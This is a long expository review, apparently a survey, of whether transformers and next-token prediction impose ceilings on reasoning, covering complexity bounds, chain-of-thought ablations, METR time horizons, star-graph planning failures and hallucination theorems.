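Written reasoning steps are slow because the model produces them one after another, so adding processors does little to speed them up. At 100 tokens per second, a million steps would take nearly three hours and a billion would take about four months. The computation for attention also grows with the square of the chain's length. Merrill and Sabharwal consider a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer "likely intractable in practice". Written steps therefore let a transformer solve any problem in P in principle, but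 the time and computation required can make this impractical.

### Looped models and unwritten reasoning

A model can also gain depth without writing anything. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers over the text several times, and the number of repetitions can depend on the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a block of eight layers, repeated ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and followed by nine more layers, can follow n shuffles. For 1,000 shuffles, 89 layers are enough because the loop combines the shuffles in pairs, as the team does. Writing down every arrangement would take 1,000 passes through the whole network.

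They prove a similar result for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of n points. Depth that grows with log n is again enough, and 128 points would need no more than 32 layers. But this construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is more than two million in that case.

Other models reason in vectors instead of words. Coconut ("chain of continuous thought") feeds the last layer's vector back in as the next input, without turning it into a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares this method and looped transformers with written chains. It represents a calculation as a graph with one node for each operation. A written chain works through the nodes one at a time, whereas a looped or latent model can process all nodes at the same level together. For example, adding eight numbers in pairs takes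 seven additions but only three levels.

TCᵏ is defined like TC⁰, except that the depth may grow as the k-th power of log n. If the number of rounds grows at the same rate, looped and latent models can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while a written chain with the same number of steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. This advantage requires a network wide enough to hold many intermediate results at once, and Xu and Sato's proof allows a different network for each input length.

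A round of looping also takes more computation than writing a token, because it recomputes every position. Xu and Sato argue that the two still take a similar amount of time, because when a model writes a token, the chip spends much of its time fetching stored keys and values from memory, which leaves its arithmetic units partly idle.

Written reasoning steps have an advantage of their own, because the model can sample tokens at random. It can therefore estimate how many solutions a problem has, even in some cases where counting them exactly would be infeasible. Xu and Sato prove that, under standard assumptions, deterministic latent reasoning cannot match this for certain problems.

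Unwritten computation gets a transformer past the TC⁰ bound only if the number of successive rounds grows with the input. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a transformer with a fixed number of latent steps is still a constant-depth circuit. The same applies to a model that fills in a whole passage over a fixed number of rounds, and to filler tokens, which give the network more positions but no more depth. A looped transformer with a variable number of rounds escapes the bound and keeps attention, so the bound is not by itself a reason to abandon attention.

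### Experiments with the chain removed

He and colleagues tested the theory by letting models write a chain of thought and then erasing it before they answered. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth threshold circuit of polynomial size can reach. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the ceiling for random lists of the 60 even shuffles of five objects is barely above 1/60, or 1.67%, once the lists are long enough. A single pass would then do little better than guess, so the limit does not depend on a few unusual inputs.

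The first models were small transformers, mostly with four layers, trained from scratch. With a chain that recorded the arrangement after every shuffle, they answered correctly every time on lists of up to 128 shuffles. When He and colleagues replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models trained with reinforcement learning on final answers also did far worse without their chains. On lists of 32 shuffles, they scored 71% to 80% with them and at most 1.9% without them.

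He and colleagues also trained models to give the arrangement after every shuffle without a chain of thought. In a single pass, models with two layers could follow about 8 shuffles, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110, however long the list was. As in Merrill and Sabharwal's experiment, a modest increase in depth let models follow a considerably longer list but did not remove the limit.

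They then gave the same problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt described an object with 60 possible orientations, and the model had to name the final one after a series of rotations. When the largest model, Qwen3-32B, could use its full chain of thought, it was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. No model scored above 3% when filler replaced the chain.

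Results on competition mathematics were similar. On MATH-500, a set of such problems, erasing the chain reduced the accuracy of four open-weight reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American contest, Qwen3-32B lost 82 points. Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. Shuffling the tokens reduced accuracy as much as erasing the chain.

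He and colleagues kept only the first half of each reasoning chain that Qwen3-32B wrote for the 2024 AIME problems. With these shortened chains, the model answered 33% of the problems correctly, and the answer already appeared in 38% of the chains. These models evidently depend on what they write. But nobody knows the ceiling of these benchmarks, so the losses cannot show how much of the mathematics is beyond every single-pass transformer. A model trained to answer immediately might also lose less.

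The evidence that extra width cannot replace depth is weaker for search than for shuffles. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 54 transformers on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The models learned from written records of searches, including the dead ends. One set of test problems came from depth-first search, which follows one line of play until it fails and then backs up. On this set, doubling the width of a 12-layer model quadrupled its main parameters from 85 million to 340 million, but the best accuracy barely changed, from 53.15% to 52.95%. At 24 layers, doubling the width changed it from 52.8% to 53.4%.

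Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a limit that only more layers can overcome. But the best accuracies at 12, 24 and 48 layers also lie within one point of each other, so adding layers did not help either. Deep models did beat wide ones in all 18 comparisons at the two larger sizes with absolute position encoding, which the original transformer used. The gap fell below one point with rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens.

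The proposed depth limit is an assumption in the paper's proof, and the authors fitted its curve to the same 54 models. The cap of 512 tokens per answer may explain more of the plateau, because even the reference searches reach the target within that cap on only 46% to 49% of the problems.

A separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives clearer support for splitting work into successive passes. It tested eight open-weight language models on tool calls nested eight levels deep. Their accuracy was 1% to 15% when they had to resolve all the levels together, and 43% to 99% when each call to the model covered one level.

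### What weights can express and what training finds

In several of these experiments, models fell well short of what the proofs allow. He and colleagues included a problem that combines shuffles of four objects with counting in fives. The problem is in TC⁰, so a constant-depth circuit can solve it, but their models without a chain of thought reached only 25% accuracy on lists of 128. They attribute this to training failing to find the circuit.

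Without a chain of thought, the Qwen3 models failed after four rotations. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 13 layers are enough to combine four shuffles. Interpreting the wording takes some more, but models of this size have dozens of layers. The Qwen3 models did just as badly on addition modulo 60, which threshold circuits can do at constant depth. The TC⁰ limit therefore doesn't explain their failures on such short lists.

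Written steps did not guarantee success either. The problem with twelve rotations can be solved in twelve short steps, but Qwen3-32B scored only 7.5% on it with its full chain. The small models scored at chance when their chains skipped some of the intermediate arrangements, although four layers can combine about 30 shuffles in one pass when training supplies the correct arrangement at every position.

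*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the two kinds of limit. The task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central point. The model receives the links and the end point of one branch, and has to name the first point on that branch. All branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the route internally before it answers. Training rewards only the correct final answer, and each model trains on branches of a single length, so it cannot work up from easier cases.

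A transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters learned to solve branches of length three but failed at four. Adding layers, width or attention heads did not help. The much larger Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o reached length five after further training on the task. Outsiders could not train GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues gave it worked examples in the prompt and switched off its written reasoning. It reached length seven. A model passed if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches, which is a lenient criterion.

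Large language models trained directly on graphs of length six, seven or eight never did better than guessing. But models trained on length five could solve graphs of up to length eight without further training. These networks can therefore represent a solution to the longer problems, but training on those problems alone does not find it. This is probably because the training signal does not reward a partly correct strategy, so a model that has learned four of eight steps scores no better than one that has learned none.

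Changes in training can lift this learnability limit. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to look ahead at least 15 steps in a single pass after training on a mixture of short and long problems. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the route backwards from the end point, the models solved graphs of length 20 after only 20 training updates. Neither change requires a new architecture. But Xu and colleagues trained only transformers, so it remains open whether a recurrent or looped network would discover the longer strategies from final answers alone.

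## Whether predicting the next token sets a limit

The networks that Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained could represent strategies that they did not learn in training. Most of a language model's training is next-token prediction, and several researchers argue that this objective limits what a model can become. Their best-known arguments are that errors build up over a long answer, that a model fails to learn some kinds of planning from correct text, and that even a good predictor must make false statements. Developers can also train recurrent networks to predict the next token, so an argument against the objective isn't necessarily an argument against the transformer architecture.

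### Errors that build up over a long answer

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, an interview from March 2024, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that every token a model writes has some chance of taking it outside the set of reasonable answers. If that chance is e for each token, an answer of n tokens stays inside the set with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that every token is correct is 37% for a 100-token answer and 0.004% for a 1,000-token answer. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the chance for 1,000 tokens to 37%, but longer answers are still less likely to be correct. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun concluded such models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc."

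The formula is correct if its premises hold. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three:

- The error rate is the same at every token.
- Errors at different tokens are independent.
- A model that has made an error never recovers from it.

LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in the interview, and a more general formula doesn't need it. Let e₁ be the chance of an error at the first token, e₂ the chance at the second if the first was right, and so on. The probability of an answer without errors is then exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ). This product shrinks exponentially if every factor stays below a fixed number less than one, but many tokens carry almost no risk. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens contains ten real decisions, each with a 1% chance of error, while the other 990 tokens finish words, close brackets or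 copy names. The answer is then right about 90% of the time.

One mistake may also make the next more likely, which can lower reliability further. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) models the loss of reliability as depending on how strongly the tokens of an answer are correlated. Majumdar also derives a reliability ceiling for every model from the uncertainty that the context leaves about the right answer. More context can remove some of that uncertainty and so raise the ceiling.

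The premise about recovery matters most for a model that writes a chain of thought. Suppose that at each token a model on the right track has a 1% chance of leaving it, and a model off the track has a 10% chance of returning. In the long run the model is on track 0.10/(0.01 + 0.10), or 91%, of the time, however much it writes. Recovery helps if only the final answer counts, but not if somebody acts on every sentence as it appears.

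A separate checker can help even more. One such checker, Lean, accepts a step of a mathematical proof only if it is valid. If a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time and retries after each rejection, it finishes a 1,000-step proof after trying about 1,010 steps on average. Without the checker, it would get the whole proof right about once in 23,000 tries. Miranda proposes testing whether a mathematical model that includes recovery from errors fits real systems better than LeCun's formula, but reports no results.

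Another objection is that an improbable answer can still be reasonable. Any particular long text is improbable, because its probability is a product of many numbers below one. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* accepts that long outputs drift away from the training distribution but denies that they must therefore be incoherent or false.

This argument doesn't depend on attention. As *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) observes, the argument is against committing to one token at a time, which recurrent language models also do. Generating text this way doesn't rule out any distribution of answers, because the probability of any text equals the product of its next-token probabilities. But some of those probabilities may be hard to compute. To choose the first word of an answer well, a network may have to work out most of the rest.

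LeCun proposes that a system should instead plan its answer before putting it into words. An energy-based model gives each pair of question and answer a number, low if they fit together and high if they don't. The system would search for an internal representation of an answer that gets a low number, and an ordinary token-by-token decoder would then turn it into text. LeCun concedes that language models can already search by writing many answers and keeping the best, but calls this "incredibly wasteful". His objection is about an efficiency limit, as defined here.

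Even if all its premises hold, the formula sets a ceiling on the length of a correct answer only if the error rate, e, cannot fall below some level above zero. Halving a small error rate doubles the length at which a model succeeds half the time. LeCun would need a separate reason why more compute and data could not keep reducing e.

### What long tasks show about the error rate

Data from the research group METR allow a rough test. METR gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by timing people. It then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the human time, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon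 of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original set of tasks, according to the announcement reposted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*.

LeCun's formula has a counterpart on this scale. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a person would need. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

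success at task length t = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, or half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord's explanation is that a long task is a series of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole.

If a model's failure rate is constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 15. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate of 27. A constant failure rate that gave 80% success at 27 minutes would give only 9% success at 4 hours 49 minutes, instead of 50%.

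Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second parameter, k, to the curve. A k of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a k below 1 means the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI models, compared with 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 would be about 44 minutes, which is closer to METR's figure but still well above it.

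METR's 27 minutes is also a reading from a fitted curve, however. Its formula has only two parameters, h and a slope β:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A single slope has to fit both the easiest and the hardest tasks, so the 50% and 80% horizons aren't independent. METR's account of the method's limits (2026) warns that better performance on hard tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) demonstrates this by replacing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks below 15 minutes with successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

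The data for Opus 4.5 were also sparse. METR's 95% interval for its 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR published the estimates in December 2025. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake that had made its curves too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons. Factors other than length also made tasks hard. A commenter on the reposted announcement notes that Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the 2-to-4-hour tasks, most of them in cybersecurity, but about half of the 4-to-16-hour tasks.

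### Mixed tasks and repeated runs

A flat curve is also possible when the failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose a model has a half-life of 30 minutes on the 40% of tasks that are hard for it and 18 hours on the 60% that are easy, with the same mix at every task length. On 27-minute tasks, it succeeds at 54% of the hard ones and 98% of the easy ones, or 80% overall. On tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, it fails nearly all of the hard ones but succeeds at 83% of the easy ones, or 50% overall. These overall rates match METR's figures for Opus 4.5 at the two lengths.

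Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce METR's entire curve if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5 meets this condition, with a ratio of about 9%. The same curve could also come from tasks in which the failure rate rises. Ord had raised the possibility of mixed tasks in a footnote to his original paper.

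METR's repeated runs show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. According to a count that Zhao cites from Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 83% of the sets of runs on the same task across METR's data are all successes or all failures. If the runs were independent, the expected share would be about 60%.

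Zhao uses such repeated runs to test whether the failure rate stays constant during a task. If it does, the chance that two separate runs both succeed on a one-hour task equals the chance that one run succeeds on a two-hour task of the same kind. The curve for double successes should then match the curve for single successes, shifted by one doubling of task length. The shift should be larger if the failure rate falls during a task and smaller if it rises.

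When Zhao compared runs from different batches, the shift was below one doubling for the five most capable models in METR's older data. This points to a rising failure rate, the opposite of Ord's revised view. In the newer data, the result held for three of the five models that allowed the comparison. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks that people had been timed on, the result disappeared for all ten leading models. His test assumes that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, and a small shift could also mean that difficulty for the model grows faster than human time. Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting, and that he checked the proofs himself.

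METR's figures for Opus 4.5 are therefore evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks, but they do not show that the model recovers from its mistakes. Human time is also only a rough proxy for the number of tokens in LeCun's formula. A better experiment would run the same tasks at several lengths, as Zhao suggests, and insert errors to see whether the model corrects them.

The trend over time is better evidence about a ceiling. METR's first paper found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and the 80% horizon at nearly the same rate. In Ord's original model, this means the failure rate per minute halved every seven months. By March 2026, METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours on a larger set of tasks.

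Very high reliability is harder to judge. With a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon of Opus 4.5 would be about 4 minutes. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under Hamilton's curve as under METR's type of curve, and that there isn't enough data to tell which curve is right. METR estimates that measuring such horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

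### What a model learns from correct prefixes

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), by contrast, argue in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* that the problem arises during training. They use the star-shaped graph that Xu, Jettkant and Ruis later adapted, but ask the model for the whole route. Suppose five branches lead out from a central point A, and one runs through B, C and D to the goal, E. The model receives all the links in random order, along with the start and goal, and has to write A, B, C, D, E.

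A person would start at the goal, E, which links only to D. D's only other link is to C, and following the links back to A shows that the route must begin with B.

Next-token training lets the model use an easier method for every step except the first. When the model has to predict C, the training program has already given it the correct beginning, "A, B", a practice called teacher forcing. Only one link leads onward from B, so the model can find C without using the goal, and it can predict D and E the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but picked up cues from the people around it.

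The shortcut doesn't work for B, because five links lead out of A. Without the given prefix, the other tokens could in principle help the model learn this step. It could first learn that D is next to E, then that C is next to D, and so build up the backward search that leads to B. But once the shortcut predicts those tokens perfectly, they leave no error from which the model could learn the search, so it has to learn to choose B from a single token.

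After such training, the average loss can look good. A model that guesses evenly among the five branches has a loss of ln 5, or 1.61, at the first step and almost none at the other three, an average of 0.40 per token. But when it writes a route by itself, it picks a wrong branch four times in five and then correctly follows that branch to the wrong end.

Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that even infinite training data of the same kind would not remove the shortcut. In their experiments, both a transformer and the state-space model Mamba failed in this way. By the two-sided test, this is a limit of the objective, since neither more of the same data nor switching to Mamba avoids it.

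The shortcut is only part of the difficulty. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis had small transformers name only the first point on the route, with no later tokens to copy, and the models still failed on longer branches. Teacher forcing makes the task harder by removing the help that the rest of the route could have given.

*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a further consequence, exposure bias. During training the model always continues a correct text, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. One bad early choice can therefore lead to a cascade of errors. If so, the independence premise in LeCun's formula is false, and long answers are less reliable than the formula implies.

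### Changing what the model has to predict

The simplest way to solve the star graph is to write the answer in reverse. If the model writes E, D, C, B, A, the prompt supplies the first point, E, and every later step follows the only unused link. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis's models solved much longer graphs this way. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the new order makes each token easier to predict. Either a person must know a suitable order, or the model must find one and write it in its chain of thought.

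Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried teacherless training, which replaces the correct earlier tokens with uninformative placeholders, so the model has to predict the whole route from the prompt. It can't use B to find C because it never sees B. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), which re-examines the failure, notes that the method "did not work consistently", but counts its successes as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the problem.

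Multi-token prediction is a milder version of the same idea. From each position, the model predicts several of the following tokens at once. If it predicted four on the example graph, it would have to predict B, C, D and E from only A and the prompt. E is in the prompt and D is next to it, so the model can learn to predict D first and then work back to C and B, with each link making the one before it easier to learn. The model therefore still gets a training signal for the backward search. Predicting only two tokens ahead would help less, because at A the model would have to find B and C without first learning D.

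Diffusion language models go further and drop the fixed order of prediction. In a common version, the training program blanks out random tokens, and the model fills them in using the text on both sides. To write, the model starts with a blank passage and fills it in over several rounds. On the star graph, it could fill in D first, then C, then B. During training, it would sometimes see C when predicting B, which makes that prediction easy. At other times it would see only the goal and have to search.

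These mechanisms are reasons to expect better planning on problems like the star graph, but they don't establish how much ordinary text has this structure. Changing the objective can also have drawbacks. The scaling study described earlier found that diffusion models need more text than Chinchilla's recipe calls for to make the best use of compute. Both multi-token prediction and diffusion can use transformer layers, so a developer can change what the network predicts while keeping attention.

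### Theorems about false statements

The strongest-sounding claims about language models concern hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli base a theorem on a method that goes back to Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. As Mohsin and colleagues restate it, the theorem is that for any collection of models that a computer program could list one after another, there is some computable function for which every model gives at least one wrong answer.

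We can prove this by numbering the models and the possible questions. We define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. The numbered models can include every stage of a model's training, so further training can't remove every error. A second model that checks the first can't either, because the pair is also a computable model.

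The theorem assumes that the truth can be any computable function, including one constructed to disagree with each model. It doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong, or whether anyone would ask the question on which the model fails. According to a second theorem, each model can be wrong infinitely often. The proof given by Mohsin and colleagues has an error. It chooses the model for question k by taking the remainder of k divided by k + 1, which is always k, so each model is contradicted only once. The proof works if the schedule instead keeps returning to every model (0; 0, 1; 0, 1, 2; and so on).

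A more concrete example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. If a language model always answered yes or no and made only finitely many mistakes, adding a table of corrections would turn it into the algorithm that Turing ruled out. A model that always answers must therefore make infinitely many mistakes. The same is true of any other computer program that always answers, whether or not it contains a neural network.

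A statistical result comes closer to the mistakes that people see in practice. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't infer from other facts. They assume that the model is calibrated, which means roughly that the statements it produces with a given probability occur about that often in the kind of text it learned from. Their theorem gives a lower bound:

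rate of false statements ≥ share of once-seen facts − miscalibration − small corrections

Suppose a training set contains a million documents, each stating one such fact, and 200,000 of the facts appear in exactly one document. Remove a document at random, and in 20% of cases its fact no longer appears anywhere in the rest. This suggests that a new document would also have about a 20% chance of stating a fact that the model has not seen. (Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.)

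A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements that were not in its training set. Some of these are true, but the model can't distinguish them from the false ones. If there are a thousand false statements, such as wrong birthdays, for every true one missing from the training set, nearly all of the 20% goes to false statements. A miscalibration of 5 percentage points would lower the bound on false statements to about 15%. The bound would be zero if every fact appeared at least twice in the training set.

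The result depends on its definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the model in this framework writes without a prompt, and that a fact is any statement the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) extends the earlier analysis from unprompted text to responses to prompts. It relates writing valid statements to the easier task of recognizing them. The test set is half valid statements and half plausible errors, and a statement is labeled valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The model's error rate when writing is at least about twice the share of the test set mislabeled this way, apart from corrections for poor calibration and for the number of valid answers.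 If 10% of the test set is mislabeled and those corrections are small, about 20% or more of what the model writes will be wrong.

This applies even when the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis covers models that reason or search for documents, and that it doesn't depend on next-word prediction or transformers. It applies to any system that fits a probability distribution to text. Replacing attention or predicting several tokens at once would not give the system information it lacks, such as a stranger's birthday.

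### The option of not answering

A model can avoid stating a falsehood by declining to answer. A program that looks up questions in a list of checked answers and writes "I don't know" if it finds nothing never hallucinates. This doesn't contradict Kalai and Vempala's theorem, because the program gives no probability to facts outside its list and so isn't calibrated in their sense. Similarly, a program can avoid mistakes on the halting problem by answering the cases it can prove and abstaining on the rest.

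Under these theorems, a model can therefore either answer every question or be right whenever it answers, but not both. Pre-training pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards matching the frequencies in the training text. Later training can teach the model to abstain, but it will then leave some questions unanswered that it would have guessed correctly.

How often a model should abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns none and a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). The threshold is zero without a penalty, 50% with a penalty of one point and 90% with a penalty of nine. To apply this rule, the model must estimate its chance of being right reasonably well, so some calibration remains useful.

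### What training on outcomes changes

Reinforcement learning on outcomes changes the premises of all these arguments, although the model still writes one token at a time. The model learns from its own text, including its mistakes, which reduces the mismatch behind exposure bias. If it notices an error, goes back and reaches the right answer, training rewards the whole attempt. Training can therefore make the model more likely to recover from errors, whereas LeCun's formula assumes that recovery is impossible.

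On the star graph, the shortcut alone is no longer rewarded. A model that guesses the first branch completes the correct route once in five attempts, and only that attempt receives a reward, so training now reinforces the choice of B. The method becomes much less efficient when success requires many correct choices. With eight choices in a row, each among five options, a model that guessed would succeed once in 390,625 attempts. Outcome rewards are therefore most useful when pre-training has already made success reasonably likely, or when the model can write intermediate steps that let it search for the answer instead of guessing.

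Outcome training reduces hallucination only if a wrong answer scores lower than "I don't know". It also requires a way to score the result. METR notes that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, which makes it hard to build automatic tests that don't overestimate performance in real work. In follow-up studies, METR found that AI agents performed substantially worse when their work was scored as a whole rather than only by an automatic check. The time horizons it measured were also 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software and research tasks, which METR attributes partly to poor perception.

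In 2024 LeCun predicted that systems able to plan their answers would have a blueprint "extremely different" from that of autoregressive language models. Models trained on outcomes now work through problems in long chains of thought, but they still use the transformer and produce one token at a time. LeCun considered this kind of search through text wasteful and claimed that planning in an abstract space would take less computation. That question about efficiency remains open, and only a comparison at equal compute can answer it.

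## What failures and successes on reasoning tests show

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks generalize well to cases that resemble their training examples and badly to cases that don't. In the 2022 Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he doubted that larger models and more data would fix this, and called for systems that combine networks with explicit symbolic rules. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) lists other critics with related views. Emily Bender and colleagues call language models "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns they have observed, and Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues describe their reasoning as fragile pattern matching.

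The argument that the transformer architecture imposes a ceiling depends on the claim that transformers can only interpolate, meaning they answer a new case from its similarity to known cases. If so, a transformer's training examples limit what it can do, and extra scale only fills the gaps between them. But a model may interpolate because that is usually enough to predict the next token, and the same architecture might do something else where interpolation fails.

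### Puzzles of adjustable size

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models on problems that can be made longer by adding steps, such as multiplication. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. The researchers drew each calculation as a graph of small steps and found that models tended to succeed when their training data had contained the same pieces of the graph. Versions of GPT-3 trained on multiplication were almost perfect on problem sizes included in that training but failed on larger ones.

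These results fit Marcus's view of what models do, but they don't show that a transformer cannot multiply. Constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply numbers of any length, so the TC⁰ bound doesn't explain the failure. Instead, transformers may have trouble learning to multiply.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, extended the test to models that write a chain of thought. One of its four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, and giving the models the solution method hardly helped. Near that size, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones.

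*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply by Alex Lawsen with Anthropic's Claude Opus listed as co-author, argues that the scoring measured more than reasoning. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models had to print every move, and moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for fifteen disks. At ten tokens per move, that answer would take about 330,000 tokens, far more than the models could write. In another puzzle, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. No solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat for three, yet the test counted every answer to those cases as a failure. The models did well when Lawsen asked them to write a program that prints the Hanoi moves, rather than list the moves themselves.

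The reply explains only part of the collapse. By the same estimate, a ten-disk answer takes about 10,000 tokens, which was within the models' limits, yet they still failed. Small slips could explain much of that, because by LeCun's formula even a 0.1% error rate per move gives only a 36% chance of getting all 1,023 moves right. But the models also failed at a solvable river crossing with three pairs, which takes just 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples with more than two pairs are rare on the web, which is the explanation Marcus would expect. Neither paper trained another architecture on the same data, so neither shows whether a different network would have done better.

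### Plateaus in transformers of known design

*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) reports a plateau that looks like the predicted one. Marín tested two families of openly available transformers, OPT and Pythia, on multiple-choice mathematics questions from MMLU. As model size increased from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the loss on these questions fell by 31%, but accuracy stayed between 19% and 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. But on arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%.

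The larger models in these series were trained on no more text than the smaller ones. Pythia's developers trained every size on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, in the same order, so that researchers could compare sizes fairly. OPT's sizes also share one corpus. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, increasing model size this way shrinks the size term but leaves the data term unchanged. More text can raise MMLU scores considerably, as Chinchilla's lead over the larger Gopher showed. Scores that stay flat as models grow on fixed data are therefore only weak evidence that the architecture is the limit.

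The scores also have problems. A model that cannot do the mathematics and always picks the same letter will score the share of questions for which that letter is correct, which can easily be below 25%. In a second experiment, Marín gives baselines of 50% and 43.8% on MMLU for two of the OPT models, which are hard to reconcile with 19% to 20%. Those two figures match 8/16 and 7/16, so the second sample may have had as few as 16 questions. Marín ran the tests in January 2024 and leaves open whether the plateau comes from the architecture or from how these two families were trained.

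Another claimed ceiling comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. In *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*, Ingram and Merritt (2025) adapted a transformer with 1.7 million parameters separately to each of 302 kinds of ARC puzzle, using 400 examples per kind. On 210 of these kinds, the model coloured more than 80% of the cells correctly but got fewer than 10% of the grids entirely right. Ingram and Merritt call this a "compositional gap", meaning that the model learns local patterns but cannot assemble them into a whole.

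Arithmetic alone would produce a gap like this, even if models had no special difficulty assembling parts. If errors in a grid of 100 cells are independent, a model needs 97.7% accuracy per cell to get even 10% of grids entirely right. At 80% per cell, it would almost never get one entirely right. If a rule changes only a few cells, a model can also get most of the grid right by copying the input.

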